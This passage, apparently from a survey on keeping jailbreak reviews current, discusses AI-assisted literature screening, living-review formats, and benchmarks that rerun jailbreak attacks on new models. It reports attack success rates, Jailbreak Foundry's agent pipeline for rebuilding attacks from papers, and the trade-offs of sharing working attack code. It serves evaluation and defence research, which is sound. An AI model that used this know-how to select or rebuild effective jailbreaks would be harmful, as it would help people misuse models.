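The interviewees would let AI do repetitive work that they could check, such as counting papers, recalculating statistics and extracting data. Some also wanted it to suggest search terms, do a first screening of papers or give a second opinion. They wanted to interpret trends and write the main argument themselves, because they expected AI to produce shallow analysis. One worried that a survey written so that AI could update it easily would be dull to read.

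Another interviewee pointed out that missing papers are harder to spot in a list than irrelevant ones. Somebody has to read a sample of the papers an AI system rejected to estimate how many relevant ones it overlooks. The paper by Fok and colleagues appeared in April 2025, so the interviewees' opinions are about older AI systems than those available now. They are also expectations about what AI can do, not measurements.

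*CRUISE-Screening* (Kusa, Knoth and Hanbury, 2023) describes an early tool for living reviews that sends the same queries to several academic search engines, removes duplicates and helps the user screen the results. The user can rerun the search at any time. But the search engines could filter papers only by year, so an update in December would retrieve the whole year's papers again, and the program had to identify those it had already found.

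The program can screen papers automatically in two ways. A simple classifier can start after the user has accepted at least three papers and rejected at least three, and the user can retrain it with more decisions. Alternatively, a language model answers questions about whether each paper meets the inclusion criteria, though Kusa and colleagues warned users that these answers could be unreliable. They demonstrated the tool but did not measure how much time it saved or how many papers it missed.

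The audit in *Frontier Lag* offers more recent evidence on how accurately AI can extract data from papers. The DeepSeek model that screened its papers also decided whether each abstract drew a conclusion about AI in general. Compared with labels based on the work of two human coders, it found about 76% of the abstracts that did so and correctly rejected about 95% of the others. The rate it would report on average follows the same formula as for a jailbreak judge:

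reported rate = 0.76 × 52.5% + 0.05 × 47.5% ≈ 42%

The model's raw count was therefore about ten percentage points too low, and the researchers needed the human labels to correct it. When they ran the extraction twice on the same papers at the least random setting, the two runs gave the same answer to this question for only 88.7% of them. An author who updated a survey this way could see a statistic change slightly even if no new papers had appeared.

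People found some of these tasks difficult too. The two coders independently named the same main model for only 72.3% of 177 papers, partly because a paper can test several models without making clear which is most important. Survey authors would need a precise rule for which model, attack setting and success rate to record before asking an AI system to fill in a table of jailbreak results.

Iacono used AI even more extensively in his audit of 40 studies. He used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to find papers, compare dates, check calculations, draft text and criticize the argument, and completed the work in two days. He opened the sources and made the final decisions himself. Nobody did the same audit without AI for comparison, so the example can't show whether the system saved time or improved the result. He warns that an invented source or wrong date could spread quickly from the search to the calculations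 and the text.

Both audits created a new collection of papers. Updating a survey is harder in one respect, because the system also has to find every sentence that a new result affects. Fok and colleagues suggest that future tools could point authors to the relevant text, tables and figures, and explain whether the new paper supports or challenges the existing content.

Updating a survey would be easier if authors stored their claims separately from the text. Wijkstra, Lek and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Living Literature Reviews*, using a review of research about sharing news on social media. They turned its studies and claims into small data records, each listing its source and creator. Other researchers could add records later, including ones that marked two claims as contradictory. In a prototype, readers could view the original text, see newer information by hovering over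 a passage, or read a fully updated version.

Twenty-two academics evaluated the prototype, and the living versions scored higher than the traditional one. This suggests that readers may like the format, but not that anyone would keep adding records for years. Wijkstra and colleagues also suggest that a claim is more likely to be true if more papers and authors support it. This could be misleading for jailbreaks, because ten papers that use the same poor judge can all be wrong in the same way.

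### Other ways to publish updates

Authors can keep readers informed with a living review, numbered editions of a survey, short reports between editions, or a list of papers that other people can extend.

| Format | Cost | Credit to authors | Peer review | Ease of citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living review | Regular searches and revisions | Mostly for the first version | First version, then again after important changes | Good if readers cite the version and date |
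| Numbered editions | A lot of work at long intervals | Possibly a new publication each time | Possible for every edition | Good, because each edition stays the same |
| Interim reports | Less work per report, but a team has to remain available | A separate publication for each report | Depends on the publisher | Good, but readers also need the main report |
| Community paper list | Little work per entry, shared among contributors | Contributor names and requests for citations | Usually none | Poor unless readers cite a saved version |

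Numbered editions are the easiest to cite, because each is a finished document. They can also take a great deal of work. Fok and colleagues mention the US government's summary of climate science, which federal law requires every four years. More than 500 authors worked on the latest edition. A jailbreak survey needs far fewer people, but one updated only every four years would miss several generations of models between editions.

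Interim reports let authors update only what has changed. The International AI Safety Report, a large review of the risks of general-purpose AI, publishes short Key Updates between its full editions. A jailbreak survey could likewise add a few pages of new results on defenses and leave its definitions and history unchanged. The main disadvantage is that people who find only the old edition may not know about the update. The publisher can reduce this problem by adding a notice to the old edition with a link to the update.

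Peer review is harder for a living review because reviewers can't check the whole text every month. At F1000Research, whether another round of review should begin depends partly on what each new search finds. A reversed conclusion would need another round, though a new citation might not. arXiv's rule on review articles could delay updates as well as the first version.

Community lists avoid most of these delays. *Awesome-Jailbreak-on-LLMs*, for example, sorts papers into attacks, defenses and evaluations, and gives a date, title, venue and links for each. Anyone can suggest an addition. The maintainers name contributors and ask users to cite the maintainers' papers, so both groups get some credit for the work.

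The list goes out of date mainly by missing new papers. Its tables have no columns for success rates or judges, so it contains few statements that can become false. The newest entries in another GitHub user's copy are from November 2024, and someone who found this copy through a search engine could easily mistake it for the current list. The entries also contain mistakes. The separate papers on the attacks RLbreaker and AutoJailbreak have the same link, and *Do Anything Now* appears under May 2024 although the preprint came out in 2023. Readers can use such a list to find papers, but not to decide which results to believe.

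Authors can also combine formats. Iacono suggests they put dated results and data in a preprint, which they can revise quickly, and save a journal article for conclusions they expect to last. A jailbreak survey could similarly pair a peer-reviewed introduction to attack types and explanations with a separate table of success rates that has its own version number. The authors would have fewer pages to update, and readers could cite the exact version of the table they used. Somebody would still have to maintain the table, and universities and funders may not count this work as a publication.

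## Benchmarks that rerun old attacks on new models

A living review can only include results that somebody has measured. If no team has tested an old attack on the newest model, the review's table will have an empty cell for that pair, however often the reviewers search for new papers. The reviewers could fill these gaps by keeping a collection of attacks and running all of them on each new model, with the same requests, attempt limits and judge. A program could then add the success rates and test dates to the table. Researchers have built most of the parts for this since 2024, but they have not always maintained them.

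### JailbreakBench and HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues created *HarmBench* in 2024 to compare attacks under the same conditions. They published their own test output separately, as *HarmBench Results (1.0)* (2024), and pointed users to code that prints tables of attack success rates from it. A survey author can use these files to rebuild a table without running any attacks. The download is 10.4 GB even though the researchers left out the logs for text attacks. Those logs record the intermediate prompts, so without them another team can't trace how a text attack arrived at its final prompt.

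JailbreakBench, which Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues launched in the same year, stores attack prompts, and anyone who submits an attack has to include the prompts it produced. It also has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, fixed system prompts and scoring functions, and leaderboards for open and closed models. Its creators promised to expand and adapt it.

Most of the recorded changes to JailbreakBench came in its first few months. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of jailbreakbench*, a page in an index of open-source software, lists four releases. The latest, version 1.0.0, added judges and defenses on June 13, 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The benchmark's requests on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, were last updated on September 26, 2024. As of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms dated the last code change to April 4, 2025.

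HarmBench's results file dates from February 27, 2024. According to *Expanding HarmBench*, a forum post from March 2025, a member of the team said they were not planning a follow-up. Other researchers still take test requests from both benchmarks, so the requests have stayed in use longer than the results tables.

### What to store and what to rerun

A survey team that wanted to regenerate its own tables would need to keep more than a list of attacks:

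| Part of the test | What to store | When to use it again | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Exact wording and type of harm | In every run | Whether a model should refuse each one |
| Attacks | Fixed prompts, or code with its helper model and attempt limit | For every new model or snapshot | Whether the code matches the original attack |
| Target model | Snapshot, settings, known safeguards and test date | On a schedule, in case of silent updates | Whether a low rate reflects refusals or confusion |
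| Answers | Full text, with restricted access | When the judge changes | Whether apparent successes would really help an attacker |
| Judge | A downloaded model, or the exact version and instructions | In every run | Whether its verdicts still agree with people's |

Fixed prompts take little compute to rerun, and every model gets the same ones, but they don't change when a model refuses. Attack code can write new prompts for each model, as a real attacker would. However, it takes more compute to run, and its results depend on the helper model and many small settings.

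A program can update the numbers in a survey, but it can't reliably rewrite the sentences about them. If an attack's success rate against a defense rises from 2% to 60%, someone has to rewrite the paragraph that calls the defense robust.

### How Jailbreak Foundry rebuilds attacks

Larger collections have followed the two from 2024. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), for example, combines 19 attacks, 29 defenses and 19 evaluation methods, and covers 14 models. But engineers had to add each new attack to such collections by hand, often weeks or months after its paper came out. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automated this step with three AI agents.

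The first agent, the planner, reads the paper, including its appendices, and any code that the original researchers released. It then writes a detailed specification of the attack. The coder turns the specification into a module, a small program that works with a shared library. The auditor compares the module with the specification line by line, without running it, and sends it back if a step, prompt or parameter differs. After a limited number of rounds, the system runs the module under the conditions in the paper, with the same model, requests and judge where possible, and calculates

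gap = reproduced ASR − published ASR

Writing, checking and briefly testing a module took 28.2 minutes on average and ranged from 3 to 96 minutes. The full run, whose results are compared with the published rate, takes additional time. In a sample of 12 attacks, the agents used an average of 3.86 million tokens per attack. About 84% of these were cached, meaning the models had already processed the same text, so the total overstates the cost.

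Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers and compared their success rates with the published ones. The average gap was only +0.26 points because rates that came out too high and too low almost canceled out. The mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, was 5.7 points, and individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20. Eighteen attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than ten. Three gaps in their table don't match the rates beside them, and recalculating them raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9.

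Some of these differences may be due to chance. The published rates averaged 84%. If an attack's true success rate is 84%, two independent runs of 50 requests each will differ by about 6 points on average. With several hundred requests per run, chance would explain much less.

The results weaken the claim by Rando and colleagues that unreported updates make results on closed models "nearly impossible" to reproduce. All 30 comparisons used closed models, and some of the attacks dated from 2023. One attack from November 2023 had a published rate of 41.6% on GPT-4 and a reproduced rate of 42.0%.

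### What the close match leaves open

The 30 attacks are not a random sample. Fang and colleagues included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and attacks from papers that use a common test set may be easier to rebuild. They left out white-box attacks and attacks that use images. For each paper, they compared one result, usually the one for the newest GPT model in the main table. The study therefore can't show what share of all jailbreak papers other researchers could reproduce.

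The procedure also favored high success rates. If a module's rate was more than ten points too low, another agent looked for the cause and corrected the module once. Four attacks had rates more than ten points too high and got no such correction. For six attacks with large shortfalls, this correction narrowed the average gap from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without it, the average gap for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points, which is still small.

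In the case with the +20 gap, the rebuilt attack retried more persistently than the original. A survey that listed its 88% success rate under the original attack's name would describe a somewhat stronger attack. The results table also identifies the target models only by general names, such as "GPT-4" or "GPT-4o", and not by snapshot. When results match, a reader therefore can't tell whether the model stayed the same or two differences canceled out.

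The published rate can be a poor measure of danger even when the rerun matches it exactly. The researchers used each paper's own judge where they could, so they would also have reproduced its mistakes. For example, a judge that counts empty answers as successes will probably do so again. For three attacks that people had originally judged, they used GPT-4o to score the results.

The original code made a large difference. Reproduced success rates averaged 2.0 points above the published ones for the 22 attacks where the agents had usable code, and 4.5 points below for the eight they built from the paper alone. In a separate test, the researchers rebuilt five attacks both ways. The average success rate was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one complicated attack, the code raised the success rate by 48.6 points.

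Results also depend on the AI models that rebuild the attacks. When Fang and colleagues replaced only the planner's model with Kimi K2.5, that attack's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. Someone who ran the weaker version on a new model could easily conclude that the developer had fixed the problem. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to test each module on the original target, or on a model known to be vulnerable, before using it on a new one.

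Fang and colleagues also compared four modules by hand with the original code and found that none changed the attack's main method. They did not do this for the other 26.

### Thirty attacks under one procedure

Once the modules worked, Fang and colleagues ran all of them on ten models, with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. Three of the models show how much an average can hide:

| Model | Average ASR | Lowest | Highest |
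|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

One attack on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, succeeded on 82% of requests, while half of the attacks never worked. The model looks safe on average, but attackers can choose the attack that works best, so a regenerated survey table would need a row for each attack.

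General advice about which kinds of attack work best can also go out of date. On GPT-4, attacks that used the model's responses to improve the next prompt succeeded 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 45.0% for attacks that tried many independent variations. On GPT-5.1, the order reversed: the first group averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%. The groups contained only six and five attacks, so a few unusual results could have caused the reversal. Still, a survey that ranked the two approaches by their results on GPT-4 would have misled readers about GPT-5.1.

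These comparisons are fairer than those between separate papers, but the researchers kept each attack's own attempt budget to stay faithful to the original methods. They also plotted success against token use and found that some attacks with high success rates used far more tokens than others that did nearly as well. A survey could list token use in a column next to the success rate.

### Replacing the prompts in a benchmark

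In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) renew a benchmark by generating new fixed prompts. In their main version, they used four existing attacks to turn 200 harmful requests from HarmBench into a large pool of prompts. They tested the pool on four small open models and kept the 500 prompts that worked on the most models. Users of the benchmark then test every model with the same 500 prompts.

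The chosen prompts had an average success rate of 81.8% on ten other models, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts picked at random from the pool. So prompts that had worked on several small models often worked on larger and newer ones too. But if selection goes so far that nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, the benchmark can't show which models are safer.

Zhang and colleagues measured this by counting the pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The most successful prompts separated 32 of the 45 possible pairs among ten models. Another selection method, which spread the prompts more evenly over the requests, separated 38 pairs but had a lower average success rate of 73.3%.

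To test whether a renewed benchmark gives similar results, they built a second one without any of the original 500 prompts. They compared the two rankings of the ten models with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

τ = 1 − 2d / 45

Here d is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. The result was 0.822, so the rankings disagreed on four of the 45 pairs.

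This is good evidence that new prompts can preserve most of a ranking, but not that success rates stay the same. A change from 40% to 50% between versions could come entirely from the prompts. A survey team that changed versions would need to run both on a few of the same models and label each rate with its version.

The prompts are also only in English, and none of them adapts to the model under test. A new model could resist all 500 and still fail against an attacker who studies its refusals. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and recommend the benchmark as an addition to red teaming, not a replacement.

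### The cost of a rerun

The number of answers that researchers have to collect is

answers = A × M × R × k

where A is the number of attacks, M the number of models, R the number of requests per attack and k the number of attempts per request. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, the 500 stored prompts take the place of A × R, because each already combines an attack with a request. In the larger of their tests, on 13 models with one attempt per prompt, this gives

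500 × 13 × 1 = 6,500 answers

and as many verdicts from the judge. Adding one model takes only 500 more answers. A team that added seven leading models a year, about as many as took the lead in the earlier example, would need 3,500. Rerunning all 13 models every month to catch silent updates would take 78,000 answers a year.

Attacks that generate prompts during the test require more computation. *Jailbreak Foundry* includes 30 attacks and ten models, which form 300 combinations. Testing each combination once on 100 requests, the number in JailbreakBench's set, would produce 30,000 answers. If every attack used 20 attempts per request, the total would be 600,000, plus the calls to helper models. Under the same assumptions, a new model would add between 3,000 and 60,000 answers. Survey authors could limit the computation by running the least demanding attacks after every update and the most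 demanding ones only after major releases.

### Changes to models, requests and judges

Rerunning old attacks on new models keeps a table current, but researchers can't test new attacks on retired snapshots. Including a few downloaded open-weight models in every run helps, since researchers can test attacks from 2024 and 2028 on the same weights.

The helper models that attacks rely on can also become unavailable. In one of the attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, the default helper came from a provider that was no longer available, so GPT-4o mini replaced it. The attack did slightly better than in the original paper, but Hong and colleagues saw another attack's success rate more than double after its helper model was changed. A survey would need to note that this result comes from a modified version of the attack.

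Another problem is that developers can train their models on public prompts. JailbreakBench presents this as a benefit, since the stored prompts can speed up safety training, but training on the prompts also makes a falling attack success rate harder to interpret.

Researchers can check whether a model has become safer or only learned the old prompts by testing it on both the old prompts and new ones generated with the same attack methods. If the old prompts work 5% of the time and the new ones 50%, the model has probably learned the old ones without becoming much safer. The check is weaker if developers also use those methods to generate training data, but a model that resists new prompts from a known method has still improved in a way that matters to users.

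Changing the judge is easier to deal with, as long as the team has kept the full answers. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, for example, *Jailbreak Foundry* could rescore the stored answers with a new judge and publish both sets of rates for a while.

### Code that stops working

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu and colleagues tried to run the code for 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, dating from November 2022 to November 2024. Two doctoral researchers worked independently, with up to four hours per benchmark, and the better result counted. Only 39% ran without changes, and only 16% had faultless installation instructions. Newer benchmarks were not significantly better than older ones.

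These percentages seem to refer to all 31 benchmarks, which would mean that 12 ran unchanged. Four of the 31 had no public code, so the share among the rest would be 44%. The test is also strict in that a benchmark that needed a small correction did not count as running unchanged.

Small corrections to code can still affect results. Some of the code used OpenAI's Python library without specifying a version and stopped working when OpenAI released version 1.0, so each team had to fix it separately. Chu and colleagues warn that papers naming the same benchmark may therefore report results from slightly different tests. Specifying the version of every library prevents this particular failure and takes little work.

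Researchers seem to value code that works. Benchmarks with ready-to-run code had more citations, but those whose code needed changes did not. The correlation doesn't prove that working code attracted the citations, because well-known research groups also had more citations and may have had more help with maintenance. Scores for code tidiness were not significantly correlated with citations.

A shared library reduces the amount of code to maintain. For the 22 attacks with usable original code, the modules in *Jailbreak Foundry* contain 9,549 lines, compared with 22,714 in the original repositories. Repairs to the shared code benefit every attack. But if the maintainers leave, all 30 attacks could stop working at the same time, and an error in the shared code could distort every result.

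Other researchers can submit attacks to a public leaderboard that Fang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. This spreads the work of adding attacks, but someone still has to check the submissions and pay for the runs. JailbreakBench also invited contributions, but its releases slowed within months. Maintainers may get as little academic credit for updates as survey authors do.

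### Sharing working attacks

Publishing exact prompts or code makes a test easier for other researchers to repeat, but it also helps people who want to misuse a model. JailbreakBench considers this risk and concludes that publishing does more good than harm, partly because earlier papers withheld prompts and other teams could not reproduce their results. Zhang and colleagues argue that releasing their code adds no significant risk because they used only attacks whose code was already public.

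That argument is stronger for individual attacks than for 500 attacks selected for being the most effective. It also depends on old attacks being mostly harmless, but FAR.AI found that combinations of public techniques still produced universal jailbreaks for two leading models in 2026.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier by reducing the work needed to run a published attack. In their conference slides, they describe it as a tool for measurement and authorized testing, not a collection of attack recipes. But their code is public, and anyone can give such a system a paper and ask it to rebuild the attack.

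Withholding attack code still seems to give some protection, even though an AI system can rewrite it in half an hour. In the researchers' comparison, the average success rate of the five attacks was about 20 percentage points lower without the original code, and the most complicated one lost almost half its success rate. Withholding code helps mainly with attacks that are hard to describe fully in a paper. It probably does little to stop simple ones, and the protection will shrink as coding agents improve.

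Model answers need separate treatment. Chu and colleagues found repositories that openly displayed successful jailbreak responses without a warning or access control, and only 6% of the benchmarks discussed ethical considerations. Survey readers don't need these answers, but the team that maintains the table does because it may want to score them again.

A survey team could publish the success rates, model versions, settings and judge instructions, but share the prompts, attack code and model answers only with researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Other teams could then audit the table without making working attacks public. Researchers outside established institutions might find it harder to get permission, and someone would have to answer access requests for as long as the table stayed in use.
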